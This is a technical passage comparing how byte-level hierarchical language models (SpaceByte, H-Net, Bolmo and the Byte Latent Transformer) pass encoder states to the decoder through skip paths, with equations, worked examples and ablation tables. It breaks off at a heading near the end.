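The wider global blocks run only at certain bytes. Slagle calls a byte *spacelike* if it isn't a letter, a digit or a later byte of a multi-byte character. The global blocks run at each spacelike byte that doesn't follow another one, and at the marker that opens the text. In "new product!" they run at the opening marker, the space and the exclamation mark. As with the cuts after spaces in dynamic pooling, the decoder gets new coarse information for the first letter of most words.

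The pseudocode shows how the two sequences separate and rejoin. The widths here are those of the smaller models in the paper:

1. The first local blocks compute a vector of 512 numbers for every byte.
2. The model copies the vectors at the selected positions into a shorter sequence.
3. It widens each copy to 1,024 numbers by putting zeros in front.
4. The global blocks process the shorter sequence, with attention over all selected positions so far.
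5. The model keeps the last 512 numbers of each output and adds them to the byte-level sequence, at the selected positions only.
6. The remaining local blocks process the whole byte-level sequence, and a final layer computes the next-byte probabilities.

Step 5 uses *index_add*, which changes only the positions in a given list. After "new␣", the decoder therefore starts from the encoder's vector for the space plus the global output. After "new␣p" and "new␣pr", it starts from the encoder's vectors alone. Unlike Hourglass's simplest upsampling, this step does not repeat the global output across the patch. Information from the global output can reach these later positions only through attention to the space in the later local blocks.

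On English books, where the average patch has about six bytes, this applies to about five positions in six. If the decoder's attention gave no weight to the selected positions, the predictions at all other positions would come from the local layers alone. Hourglass and MegaByte include coarse information in the decoder's input at every byte, whereas a SpaceByte decoder has to learn to retrieve it. But the SpaceByte decoder can use more than the latest coarse vector, because a single attention layer can combine information from all the selected positions in its window, about 85 in a window of 512 bytes.

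SpaceByte satisfies the timing rule without an extra shift. The global output stays at the position of the last byte it depends on, and local attention is causal, so the output can influence only later bytes.

At a selected position, the encoder's vector reaches the decoder twice. One copy is already in the byte-level sequence, and the other passes through the residual connections of the global blocks. If u is the sum of everything the global blocks add, restricted to the last 512 numbers, the decoder starts from

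x + (x + e + u) = 2x + e + u

where x is the encoder's vector and e is part of a learned position embedding. The other 512 numbers of each global vector give the global blocks extra room to work, but the model discards them at the end. Information that remains only in that half can't affect any prediction.

### Reach across the whole context

Slagle sets the window of the local attention equal to the width of the local vectors. In the smaller model for books, this gives a window of 512 bytes, with eight local blocks before the global blocks and eight after. The reach is

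16 · 511 + 1 = 8,177 bytes

which exceeds the model's context of 6,144 bytes. The largest SpaceByte has 26 local blocks with a window of 768 bytes, and its reach of 19,943 bytes is more than twice its context. On code, the smaller model has only 12 local blocks, so its reach of 6,133 bytes falls short of the 8,192-byte context.

These figures are upper limits. Information from several thousand bytes back would have to pass through many local vectors of 512 numbers, each of which also has to represent more recent text. The global blocks can connect two distant words in one step, so they are probably the easier route for such distant information.

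### SpaceByte against MegaByte

Slagle trained several designs with the same total computation and searched over their widths and depths. The table gives each design's best score in bits per byte. The transformer with window attention has no global model. Some later papers compare their models with altered versions of SpaceByte, such as Hwang and colleagues' SpaceByte++ or an approximation by Pagnoni and colleagues, so scores under the same name may refer to different models.

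| Model | Books | LaTeX papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based transformer (tokenizer fitted to each dataset) | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.508 |
| Byte-level transformer, window attention | 1.089 | 0.818 | 0.560 |
| MegaByte | 1.083 | 0.822 | 0.570 |
| SpaceByte, fixed patches | 1.112 | 0.804 | 0.552 |
| SpaceByte | 1.009 | 0.748 | 0.500 |

SpaceByte beats MegaByte by 0.070 to 0.074 bits on all three datasets. Slagle also compared a larger SpaceByte, trained on 30 billion bytes, with published results for a MegaByte trained on 80 billion. The two models needed similar computation per byte. On PG-19, SpaceByte scored 0.918 and MegaByte scored 1.000. Both scored 0.411 on code, but on slightly different datasets.

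The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this lead to SpaceByte's wider skip path. SpaceByte places its patch borders at words, has a local encoder and uses much longer attention windows. Its skip path carries encoder states instead of embeddings of single bytes, and its coarse vectors enter at selected positions instead of at every position.

The version with fixed patches roughly isolates one of these changes. It runs the global blocks every six bytes, or every eight on code, and keeps the rest of SpaceByte's design. Placing the blocks at word borders instead lowers the loss by 0.103 bits on books, more than SpaceByte's whole lead over MegaByte. On papers and code, it accounts for about three quarters of the lead. The fixed version also ended up with wider local layers after the search on all three datasets, so this comparison changes more than the patch borders.

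With fixed patches in both models, SpaceByte's other changes give mixed results. The fixed-patch SpaceByte is worse than MegaByte by 0.029 bits on books but better by 0.018 on both papers and code. It also uses about 50% more computation per byte, so it could train on only about 10 billion bytes, compared with 15 billion for MegaByte. The best MegaByte also used patches of four, which depend less on the skip path. These scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the wider path.

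The purely local transformer gives a better idea of what local layers could supply. It comes within 0.010 bits of MegaByte on every dataset, and within 0.060 to 0.080 bits of SpaceByte. Local layers with a long reach can therefore achieve most of SpaceByte's predictive performance without a coarse stream. But the local transformer for books has 227 million parameters, while the local blocks of the corresponding SpaceByte have 50 million and would probably do worse alone.

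An experiment could isolate the effect of the skip path by comparing two versions of SpaceByte, one whose decoder starts from the encoder's states and one whose decoder receives only embeddings of the recent bytes. Both would keep SpaceByte's patches, encoder and layer sizes, and repeat the coarse vector at every byte. Slagle's experiments don't include this comparison.

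## H-Net: a projected residual that starts near zero

Like SpaceByte, H-Net passes the local encoder's states to the decoder, but it first multiplies them by a learned matrix. Training can therefore determine how strongly the skip path contributes and which encoder features it carries. Hwang and colleagues also let the model learn its patch borders from the same encoder states, so these states are used for the skip path, the global model's input, and the patch borders.

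### From the encoder to the decoder

The local encoder turns the bytes into vectors x̂₁, x̂₂ and so on. A *routing module* compares each vector with the one before it:

p_t = ½ · (1 − cos(W_q x̂_t, W_k x̂_{t−1}))

W_q and W_k are learned matrices. The cosine is 1 if the two resulting vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A new patch starts at the first byte and wherever p_t is at least 0.5. The reasoning is that neighbouring vectors should resemble each other within a meaningful unit and differ where the context changes.

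The global model receives only the encoder vector at the start of each patch. Hwang and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors in each patch, taking their maximum in each dimension, and pooling them with attention. These versions did about equally well. They conclude that the encoder learns to gather the information the global model needs into the selected vectors.

A *smoothing module* then mixes each output of the global model with earlier ones. If ẑ_k is the output for patch k and P_k the boundary probability at that patch's first byte, the smoothed coarse vector is

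z̄_k = P_k · ẑ_k + (1 − P_k) · z̄_{k−1}

When the boundary is confident, with P_k near 1, smoothing leaves the output almost unchanged. At P_k = 0.5, the new output and the accumulated older ones get equal weight. The smoothing is there for training because z̄_k changes gradually with P_k, which provides a gradient that a yes-or-no boundary decision would not.

Upsampling repeats z̄_k at every byte until the next patch starts. With Dechunk standing for the smoothing and the repetition together, the decoder starts from

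z_t = Dechunk(ẑ, p)_t + W x̂_t

Dechunk(ẑ, p)_t is the *coarse term*. W x̂_t is the *skip term*, and W is the learned matrix, which the paper writes as "Linear".

The training loss also includes a term that controls the length of the patches. With F as the share of bytes that start a patch, G as the average of p_t and N as the target length, it is

L_ratio = N/(N−1) · ((N−1)·F·G + (1−F)·(1−G))

If F and G are equal, this term is lowest when both are 1/N. Without such a term, the model could start a patch at almost every byte. The global model would then run almost as often, which would take a lot of compute, and the skip path would have few recent bytes to supply. The model could also make patches so long that the local layers have to do most of the processing. With a target of six bytes per patch, the trained model averaged 4.8, so the skip path supplies at least 1.9 recent bytes on average.

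### A byte in the middle of a patch

Suppose H-Net starts patches at the "n", the space and the "!" of "new product!". This is realistic, since the one-stage model puts most of its boundaries at spaces. The model has read "new␣pro" and must predict the "d".

At the "o", p_t is below 0.5, so the selection step drops the "o" vector and the global model doesn't run. The coarse term is still the vector computed at the space, as it was at the "p" and the "r", so the skip term W x̂_t is the only part of the sum that depends on the "o". If the text were "new␣pre" and the "e" didn't start a patch either, the coarse term would be the same. The "p" and the "r" also reach the decoder only through skip terms, either in the encoder's state at the "o" or through the decoder's memory of the previous two positions.

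There is one small exception. The repetition of the old coarse vector shows that the "o" did not start a patch, which is at most one bit of information about it. The routing module's confidence could reveal more. The upsampler multiplies the coarse vector by a confidence c_t, which is p_t at a patch start and 1 − p_t elsewhere, and this number does depend on the "o". But H-Net applies a *straight-through estimator*, which replaces c_t with

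c_t + stopgradient(1 − c_t)

This multiplier always equals 1 when the model makes a prediction, although the gradients in training still treat it as c_t. The "o" therefore can't change the size of the coarse term. Hwang and colleagues also trained a version without the estimator, in which the multiplier could carry some information about the current byte.

The global model gets information about the "o" later, when the encoder's memory carries it forward to the "!" that starts the next patch. By then, the model has already predicted the "d". At a patch start, such as the space, both terms depend on the byte just read.

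### The balance between the two terms

Hwang and colleagues made three decisions that affect the relative weight of the two terms. One was to put a normalisation layer at the end of the encoder, the global model and the decoder. In most current transformers, the residual connections make the vector at each position grow longer with depth. If all additions were equally long and unrelated in direction, the 44 additions in 22 transformer layers would produce a vector about 6.6 times as long as a single addition, while the encoder's four layers would produce one only twice as long. The decoder's layers normalise their input, so only the relative sizes matter, and a much longer coarse vector would outweigh the skip term. Larger weights in W could compensate, but normalisation makes them unnecessary.

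The smoothing can instead shift the balance toward the skip term, because it may shrink the coarse term at an uncertain boundary while the skip term keeps its size. For example, averaging two perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector only 0.71 times as long.

The encoder's output has to suit both the global model and the decoder, which may need different features. Hwang and colleagues considered putting a matrix on the skip path, on the global model's input, or separate matrices on both. Two matrices did worse than one on the skip path, despite the additional parameters, and training went less well with a single matrix on the global model's input. They explain both results by arguing that gradients should flow back through the global model to the encoder without passing through an extra matrix. They give no figures for the rejected versions.

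Because the matrix W acts only on the skip path, the global model receives the encoder's vectors unchanged, while W extracts what the decoder needs. Training can make W amplify a feature or remove it. A feature that W removes can influence the prediction only through the global model, and not until the next patch starts. The recent model in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* has no such matrix and adds the encoder's states to the upsampled output unchanged.

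Finally, Hwang and colleagues set the residual connection close to zero at the start of training. At that point the decoder gets practically the same input at every byte of a patch, so it can't use the recent bytes. It therefore faces the same problem as in the "cat" and "dog" example. The resulting loss creates a gradient for W. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to z_t, then

∂L/∂W = Σ_t g_t x̂_tᵀ

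This can be large even when W is zero. But Wᵀg_t, the gradient that returns to the encoder along the skip path, is almost zero at first. Early in training, the encoder therefore learns mainly from gradients that come back through the global model and the routing module.

The near-zero start doesn't limit how large W can become. The optimizer, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step if the gradient keeps its direction. Hwang and colleagues' formula gives the local networks of the one-stage model three times the global model's learning rate, and W presumably shares the higher rate because it works at the byte level. Even while the learning rate is still warming up, about 900 steps in one direction would bring a weight from zero to 0.03, a typical size in a matrix of this width. The full training run has more than 200,000 steps.

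Hwang and colleagues found the near-zero start important in earlier versions of H-Net, but think it may matter less now that the learning rates differ between levels. They expect the design to encourage H-Net to use the global model's depth, with the residual in a complementary role, but they don't report how large W or the skip term is after training.

### A long reach through a fixed-size memory

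The encoder and the decoder each consist of four Mamba-2 layers. Mamba-2 is a *state space model*, a type of layer that replaces attention with a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, it updates the memory h_t with its input v_t at each byte and computes its output y_t from the memory:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + B_t v_t
y_t = C_t h_t

The layer computes a_t, B_t and C_t from its input. The factor a_t lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old memory remains at each step. Information from n bytes ago has been multiplied by n of these factors. If they are all 0.99, 37% remains after 100 bytes and only 0.004% after 1,000. But the layer can learn to keep a_t very close to 1 and preserve some of its memory for much longer.

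These local layers have no attention window, so they can reach back over the whole text, which was 8,192 bytes in training. A single Mamba-2 layer can reach that far with constant compute per byte, while SpaceByte needs many layers of windowed attention. But the Mamba-2 layer has to fit everything into a fixed-size memory, however long the text is, and Hwang and colleagues note that such layers are worse at precise retrieval. The skip path can probably carry the topic or language of a long text, but an exact copy of a rare name from thousands of bytes earlier is more likely to come from the global model's attention.

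Hwang and colleagues tested the choice of layer by replacing pairs of Mamba-2 layers in the encoder and decoder with single transformer layers, each with about as many parameters as a pair and an attention window of 1,024 bytes. On English text, the loss rose with each replacement. The version with only transformer layers was by far the worst, although it used more computation. The versions ranked in the same order in SpaceByte++, their improved SpaceByte.

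The H-Net with only transformer layers in its local networks also compressed the text less, so its global model ran more often and its coarse vectors were more up to date. Patch lag therefore can't explain its higher loss. But the encoder feeds both the skip path and the global model, and the experiment doesn't show which benefited from the Mamba-2 layers. Hwang and colleagues attribute the advantage to better compression for the global model, citing their finding that Mamba-2 layers also helped an H-Net that read ordinary tokens instead of bytes. On human DNA, by contrast, an encoder with three Mamba-2 layers and one transformer layer did slightly better than one with four Mamba-2 layers, with a perplexity of 2.705 against 2.722 (lower is better).

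### Nested skip paths

H-Net can also contain a second H-Net in place of its global model. In this two-stage version, the first stage groups bytes into short patches and the second groups those into longer ones. There are two skip paths, one inside the other:

z¹ = Dechunk(output of the global model) + W₁ x̂¹
z⁰ = Dechunk(D¹(z¹)) + W₀ x̂⁰

The superscript 0 marks byte-level vectors, and 1 marks vectors at the level of the short patches. D¹ is the decoder of the inner H-Net. The inner skip path carries one state per short patch around the global model, and the outer skip path carries one state per byte around the whole inner H-Net.

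The first stage tends to start patches at spaces and at the first few letters of a word, while the second picks out words or groups such as "such as". For "new product!", suppose the first stage selects the space and the "p", and the second selects only the space. The routes by which the byte just read can affect the next prediction are then as follows:

| Byte just read | Selected by | Routes to the prediction |
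|---|---|---|
| ␣ | both stages | global model, inner skip path, outer skip path |
| p | first stage only | inner skip path, outer skip path |
| o | neither stage | outer skip path |

The "p" goes through more processing than the "o" but still bypasses the global model. The inner encoder and decoder each have four Mamba-2 layers and one transformer layer with an attention window of 1,024 positions. Each position is a short patch, so if the patches are near their target length of three bytes, one transformer layer can look back about 3,000 bytes. The inner skip path could therefore supply exact copies of fairly distant text, which the Mamba-2 layers are less suited to do.

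### What changed between SpaceByte and H-Net

Hwang and colleagues trained models with about the same computation per byte, at two scales called Large and XL. The scores are in bits per byte on English web text.

| Model | Change | Bytes per patch (Large) | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceByte | – | 6.0 | 0.791 | – |
| SpaceByte++ | Mamba-2 in the local networks, new layer counts and widths | 6.0 | 0.760 | 0.733 |
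| H-Net (space) | adds normalisation, the matrix W and separate learning rates | 6.0 | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| H-Net (pool) | fixed patches instead of cuts at spaces | 6.0 | 0.780 | – |
| H-Net (one-stage) | learned patches | 4.8 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| H-Net (two-stage) | a second level of learned patches | 7.0 | 0.743 | 0.715 |

The largest single drop in loss, 0.031 bits, is from SpaceByte to SpaceByte++. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the local networks shrank from about 113 million parameters to 50 million, while the global model grew from about 450 million to 790 million. The drop could come from the Mamba-2 layers or from the larger global model. Part of it may also be due to the baseline, since Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their SpaceByte left out the original's learning-rate scaling.

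H-Net (space) adds the matrix W and improves on SpaceByte++ by 0.005 bits at the Large scale and 0.007 at XL. It also introduces the normalisation layers and new learning rates, so the effect of W alone is unknown. SpaceByte++ already has a residual connection, so this step compares two versions of the skip path. The small difference therefore doesn't mean that the skip path itself contributes little.

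The placement of the patches matters more. At the same average length, fixed patches raise the loss by 0.025 bits compared with cuts at spaces. On English, the one-stage model's learned patches end with the same score as cuts at spaces at the Large scale and a slightly worse one at XL, although Hwang and colleagues describe the learned patches as better. The two-stage model is clearly better than both. On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, it scored 0.703 against 0.748 for cuts at the bytes SpaceByte would choose. On code, the two methods were nearly equal.

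A flat network of 28 Mamba-2 layers scored 0.845 at the Large scale, but it is much bigger than H-Net's local networks. Hwang and colleagues ablated H-Net's smoothing, cosine comparison and straight-through estimator in turn, but not its residual connection. Removing the smoothing did the most harm and made the patch lengths fluctuate severely.

### Token models converted to bytes

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses H-Net's sum in models converted from two of the Allen Institute for AI's token models, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B. Each token model's transformer layers become the global model, and new local networks replace its tokenizer and output layer. As in H-Net, the decoder starts from the latest coarse vector plus a linear projection of the encoder's state.

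Bolmo's encoder state contains more ready-made information than H-Net's, because at each byte Bolmo adds the embedding of the longest token that ends there, taken from the original model's vocabulary. After "new␣pro", the skip path may carry a vector that the token model learned for "pro". The encoder has one mLSTM layer and the decoder has four. mLSTM is another recurrent layer type with a fixed-size memory, so the skip path can carry information from all of the preceding text, as in H-Net.

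H-Net widens its local vectors for the global model by appending the same learned numbers to each. The widened vectors still vary in only as many dimensions as the local ones. Existing token embeddings use nearly all of their dimensions, so narrower local networks would have trouble imitating them. Minixhofer and colleagues made the local vectors as wide as the global ones, with 4,096 numbers each in the larger model.

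In the first stage of training, the global model stays frozen and the local decoder learns to reproduce the token model's probabilities. The product of the byte probabilities in a patch should match the probability of the corresponding token. If the match were perfect, the probability of the next byte b after the bytes s of an unfinished token would be

P(b | s) = Σ P(tokens that begin with sb) / Σ P(tokens that begin with s)

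Suppose the token model gives "product" a probability of 0.6, "process" 0.3 and "price" 0.1. After "pr", the probability of "o" is 0.9. After "pro", "d" has a probability of 2/3 and "c" 1/3. The coarse vector supplies the same forecast throughout, and the skip path only has to supply the bytes read so far. The conversion doesn't enforce this division of work. The ordinary next-byte prediction loss is also active in the first stage, and in the second stage all the networks train on it together. The decoder can then learn to use anything else the skip path carries.

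Where the boundaries fall affects how soon the forecast is available. Hwang and colleagues had earlier built an H-Net around the frozen layers of the token model Llama 3.2 3B and trained it to start a patch at the first byte of each token. Its global model can process a complete token only once the first byte of the next token has arrived, so each forecast comes one byte late. The delay probably does little harm if that byte is a space, but if a token starts inside a word, the decoder has to predict its first letter with an outdated coarse vector.

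Minixhofer and colleagues measured the effect of such an offset on their smaller model after the first stage of training. With the tokenizer's true boundaries, the model averaged 55.7% on nine benchmarks when patches included the first byte of the next token, and 58.0% when they ended with the token. The late forecast may not be the only cause, since the encoder also matched the original token embeddings less closely when patches included the extra byte. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026), which also builds on H-Net, likewise aligns patches with the ends of tokens.

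When Bolmo processes existing text, its boundary predictor uses the next byte to recognise the end of a token. During generation, that byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts boundaries along with bytes. It has 512 possible outputs instead of 256, because each byte can come with or without a boundary after it. The model has to predict the boundary before it can use the new coarse vector, which keeps information about the next byte from leaking. H-Net's smoothing would allow such a leak, because the exact boundary probability could encode the next byte. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore trained the boundary predictor separately, on the tokenizer's boundaries.

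Bolmo 7B scored 78.6% on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and other character-level tasks, compared with 72.9% for Olmo 3 after further training on the same data. The improvement could come through the residual connection or the global model, since the global model also receives vectors built from bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues compared boundary predictors, local layers and training stages, but neither they nor Hwang and colleagues report an experiment that removes the residual connection, changes its strength or measures its contribution in a trained model.

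## The Byte Latent Transformer: encoder states as the decoder's starting point

The local decoder in the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts from the encoder's last states unchanged, then adds the coarse vectors. H-Net instead sends its encoder states through a learned matrix that starts near zero. BLT's design isn't limited to small experiments. Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their 8B model averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for a token model with the Llama 3 architecture and the same training computation.

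### Where patches end

The small auxiliary model that determines BLT's patches is the *entropy model*. Before each byte, it computes the entropy of its own next-byte probabilities:

H(xᵢ) = −Σ_v p(xᵢ = v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · log p(xᵢ = v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The entropy is 0 if one value is certain and highest if all values are equally likely. A new patch starts at xᵢ if H(xᵢ) is above a fixed threshold. Under an alternative rule, a new patch starts at xᵢ if the entropy has risen by more than a set amount since the previous byte.

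H(xᵢ) depends only on earlier bytes, so BLT can end a patch and run the global model before it predicts the uncertain byte. If "new product!" is split into the patches "new␣", "product" and "!", the decoder uses the coarse vector for "new␣" until it has read the "t" that ends "product".

Repetitive text can make the patches very long. In one example from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the phrase "10 times, with an rms deviation of about" occurs four times. The first occurrence is split into many patches, but the other three lie inside very large ones because the entropy model can predict a phrase that has just appeared. The global model hardly runs during these repetitions, so the local layers have to copy the phrase unless an earlier coarse vector already encodes it.

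Pagnoni and colleagues suspected that such long patches could harm reasoning. For their large training run, they reset the entropy model's context at every new line and used the rule based on rises in entropy. They also lowered the finished model's threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which created more patches and improved its results. The same network therefore did better with more recent coarse vectors, though it also used more computation.

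### Lookup tables that feed both routes

At each position, BLT's encoder combines the byte's own embedding with those of the strings of three to eight bytes that end there. With xᵢ now standing for the embedding of byte i, the encoder's input is

eᵢ = (xᵢ + Σₙ Eₙ[hash of the last n bytes]) / 7, for n = 3 to 8

The hash function treats the bytes of a string as the digits of a large number and keeps the remainder after division by the table size. Strings with the same remainder share a row of the table.

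Each of the six string lengths has its own table of 500,000 rows. In the 1B model, a row contains 1,024 numbers, so the tables hold about 3.1 billion numbers, three times the size of the global model. The 12 million parameters that Pagnoni and colleagues list for the encoder evidently exclude these tables. Looking up a row takes almost no computation, so the tables hardly affect the model's compute per byte.

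With patches of ordinary length, one lookup covers all the recent bytes. A row could also store what usually follows its string. Training could give the row for "produc" a vector that makes "t" more likely as the next byte. The skip path would then carry a rough prediction before any attention layer has run. Pagnoni and colleagues don't test whether the tables work this way.

### From bytes to patches

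The encoder is a small transformer, with just one layer in most of the BLT models. It turns the inputs eᵢ into byte-level states h. BLT then builds the patch vectors by *cross-attention*, a form of attention in which one sequence supplies the queries and another supplies the content. Each patch starts as a query P, made by taking the maximum of its byte vectors in every dimension. It collects further information from its own bytes only:

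P_l = P_{l−1} + W_o · softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) · V

Here Q comes from the patch vectors, K and V come from the byte vectors, and d_k is the dimension of each key vector. The matrix W_o projects the result to the output dimension.

The paper is inconsistent about which byte vectors the patches attend to. The text places the cross-attention after each encoder layer, but the equations compute the keys and values from the layer's input. If the equations are right and the encoder has only one layer, the global model receives pooled embeddings that no encoder layer has processed, while the decoder receives that layer's output. The skip path would then carry features that the global model never receives directly.

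### The decoder adds coarse vectors to encoder states

From the encoder states and the coarse vectors, the decoder computes

D₀ = h
B_l = D_{l−1} + W_o · softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) · V
D_l = TransformerLayer_l(B_l)

The first line is the skip path, where h is the output of the last encoder layer, with one vector per byte. The second line reverses the roles in the encoder's cross-attention, taking Q from the byte states and K and V from the coarse vectors. The decoder adds the result to the byte states instead of replacing them, then applies a transformer layer with attention over nearby bytes.

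Each transformer layer has residual connections of its own. With c_l for what cross-attention adds at layer l, and t_l for what the transformer layer adds, the final state of a nine-layer decoder is

D₉ = h + (c₁ + t₁) + (c₂ + t₂) + … + (c₉ + t₉)

The encoder state is therefore still a separate term in the last sum before the output layer. It enters once, while coarse information enters again before every decoder layer. In H-Net, both enter once. But c_l and t_l each depend on both routes, because the byte state affects c_l through its query, and t_l processes a mixture of byte and coarse information.

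Each byte position attends to a single coarse vector, which BLT splits into parts (two parts of 1,024 numbers each in the 1B model). The attention weights sum to one, so a byte state can shift weight between the parts but can't give the whole vector zero weight. Coarse vectors from earlier patches can also influence a prediction through the states of earlier bytes, which contain information from them. One attention layer can reach 512 bytes, which span more than 100 patches at 4.5 bytes per patch.

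D₀ already contains the encoder's features, so from the first cross-attention step onwards, the recent bytes can influence what the decoder takes from the coarse vector.

### How far back the local layers reach

The 1B, 2B and 4B models have one encoder layer and nine decoder layers, all with a window of 512 bytes. Together, the ten layers reach

10 · 511 + 1 = 5,111 bytes

The lookup tables add seven more bytes, because the embedding at the earliest position covers the seven bytes before it. In the 8B model, the decoder has only six layers, so its reach is 7 · 511 + 1 = 3,578 bytes, or 3,585 with the tables.

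These are upper limits, as in SpaceByte. Training contexts averaged about 8,000 bytes on one dataset and 16,000 on the other. Pagnoni and colleagues used the second dataset for their main 8B model, so its local layers can reach less than a quarter of an average context. Information from further back has to pass through the global model.

The local networks also make up a smaller share of the larger model. They have 125 million parameters in the 1B model and 140 million in the 8B model, while the global model grows more than sixfold. By the estimate of 2 · (m_g/P + m_l) operations per byte, with patches of 4.5 bytes, the local layers account for over a third of the computation in the 1B model and about 9% in the 8B model. Most of the ablations used 1B models, so they may overstate what local layers contribute in larger models.

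### What the ablations say about the two routes

Pagnoni and colleagues trained 1B models on 100 billion bytes with cross-attention in different places. The scores are in bits per byte.

| Cross-attention in the decoder | Cross-attention in the encoder | Training data | Common Crawl | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.446 |
| first layer | last layer | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.443 |
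| all layers | last layer | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.443 |
| all layers | all layers | 0.844 | 0.868 | 0.443 |

The total gain on the training data is 0.022 bits, of which 0.015 bits comes from adding coarse information before every decoder layer instead of only before the first. Cross-attention makes almost no difference on code. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, it helps most with large patches, where many bytes share one coarse vector. Selecting different information from that vector for each byte seems useful, although the extra layers also add computation.

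The model without cross-attention presumably still receives the coarse vectors, perhaps repeated at each byte. If so, the 0.022 bits measure the gain from delivering coarse information through cross-attention, not the value of the coarse stream itself. They don't measure the value of the skip path either, because all the versions keep it.

The lookup tables helped more on some kinds of text than on others. With 400,000 rows for each string length, they lowered the loss from 0.892 to 0.831 on Wikipedia, from 0.506 to 0.478 on code and from 0.850 to 0.826 on the training data. Tables for strings of three to five bytes helped slightly more than tables of the same size for strings of six to eight bytes. At 8B parameters, going from 500,000 to 300,000 rows changed the loss by only 0.001 bits in a short test.

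This gain may come through the skip path, the global model, or both. The skip path is a plausible source because the tables describe exactly the most recent bytes, but the same embeddings also go into the patch vectors and from there to the global model. Separating the two effects would require models that add the embeddings on only one route at a time, which Pagnoni and colleagues didn't train.

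A further ablation divided ten local layers between the encoder and decoder:

| Lookup tables | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 1 | 9 | 0.850 |
| no | 5 | 5 | 0.843 |
| yes | 5 | 5 | 0.844 |
| yes | 3 | 7 | 0.824 |
| yes | 1 | 9 | 0.822 |

Encoder layers prepare the input to both routes, while decoder layers run after the routes merge. An even split of layers between the two is slightly better without the tables, but one encoder layer and nine decoder layers do best with them. Once the tables supply the features of the last few bytes, the remaining layers seem more useful in the decoder, where they can combine these bytes with the coarse vector.

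The tables bring no benefit with five encoder layers. With three layers, the loss is 0.020 bits lower than with five, but with one it is only another 0.002 lower. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the first drop, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

### A global model with knowledge from Llama 3.1

Another experiment gives clearer evidence about what passes through the coarse stream. Pagnoni and colleagues built a BLT whose global model started from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a token model trained on 15 trillion tokens, while its local networks had no pretrained weights. The global model trained at a tenth of the local networks' learning rate, so its weights could change only slowly. The comparison models started from scratch and trained on the same data, about 220 billion tokens.

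| Benchmark | Llama 3 from scratch | BLT from scratch | BLT from Llama 3.1 | Original Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.5 | 25.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.2 | 7.3 | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 11.8 | 10.0 | 38.2 | 47.2 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 71.2 | 72.2 | 76.1 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 67.4 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 83.4 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Both models trained from scratch scored at that level. The BLT with Llama's weights scored 38.5 points higher than the other BLT, although both BLTs' local networks were trained on the same data. The extra knowledge must have come from the global model's initial weights, and it could reach the decoder only through the coarse vectors.

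However, MMLU is a favourable test for the coarse stream. Pagnoni and colleagues scored the multiple-choice tasks by comparing the probabilities of the answer characters. The answer letter is hard to predict, so a new patch probably starts there, by which point the global model has processed the whole question. The test therefore gives little evidence about predicting the later letters of a word, when the coarse vector is out of date.

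It also doesn't establish where a BLT trained from scratch stores its knowledge. The main 8B model, trained on a trillion tokens, reached 57.4% on MMLU without any weights from Llama. Some of the facts it learned could be in the local layers or the lookup tables. The transfer was also only partly successful, since it brought no gain on ARC-Easy, where the original Llama 3.1 scored 17 points higher.

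### Spelling

BLT does well on character-level tasks, which might seem to be evidence for the skip path. On CUTE, the 8B model averaged 54.1%, compared with 27.5% for the Llama 3 model trained on the same amount of data. It spelled words letter by letter with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 1.1% for Llama 3. The released Llama 3.1, trained on sixteen times as much data, averaged only 20.0%, so more data doesn't seem to replace access to the bytes.

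A decoder could spell a word from the prompt by finding it with local attention and copying one letter at a time. This could work without the global model, but the letters could also come through the coarse vectors, as they could for Bolmo on the same benchmark. Direct access to letters isn't enough for every such task. BLT scored 11.5% on swapping two characters and 7.6% on inserting one, barely above Llama 3's 7.5% on insertion. These results show that reading bytes helps, but they are only weak evidence about which route the letters take.

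### Fast BLT starts from byte embeddings

Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a decoder that doesn't start from encoder states. Its initial vectors come from an embedding table:

D₀ = Embed(bytes)

The background section of the paper that introduces *BLT-D* describes the ordinary BLT in the same way, which contradicts the equation D₀ = h in the original BLT paper. Either the design had changed by then or the later summary simplifies it. For BLT-D itself, the lookup is explicit. This is a natural choice because BLT-D's decoder has to process positions that have no bytes or encoder states yet.

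The change narrows the skip path, which now supplies only the byte's identity at each position, as in the model of Maliyawala and Lisal. The decoder has to compute any information about combinations of bytes itself. If the encoder still has the large lookup tables, only the global model benefits from them. But the path also reaches further, because the decoder's attention rule lets each byte draw on all earlier bytes instead of only those within the window of 512. Kallini and colleagues don't compare the two starting points, so their results don't show how much the encoder states contribute to BLT.

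Kallini and colleagues wanted to make generation faster. When a computer generates a single text, loading the weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. They therefore count network passes and estimate the memory traffic from the number of parameters each pass loads. They don't measure running times. In their 3B model, the global model has 2.82 billion parameters and the decoder 160 million, so most of the saving comes from running the global model less often.

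### Writing a block at once

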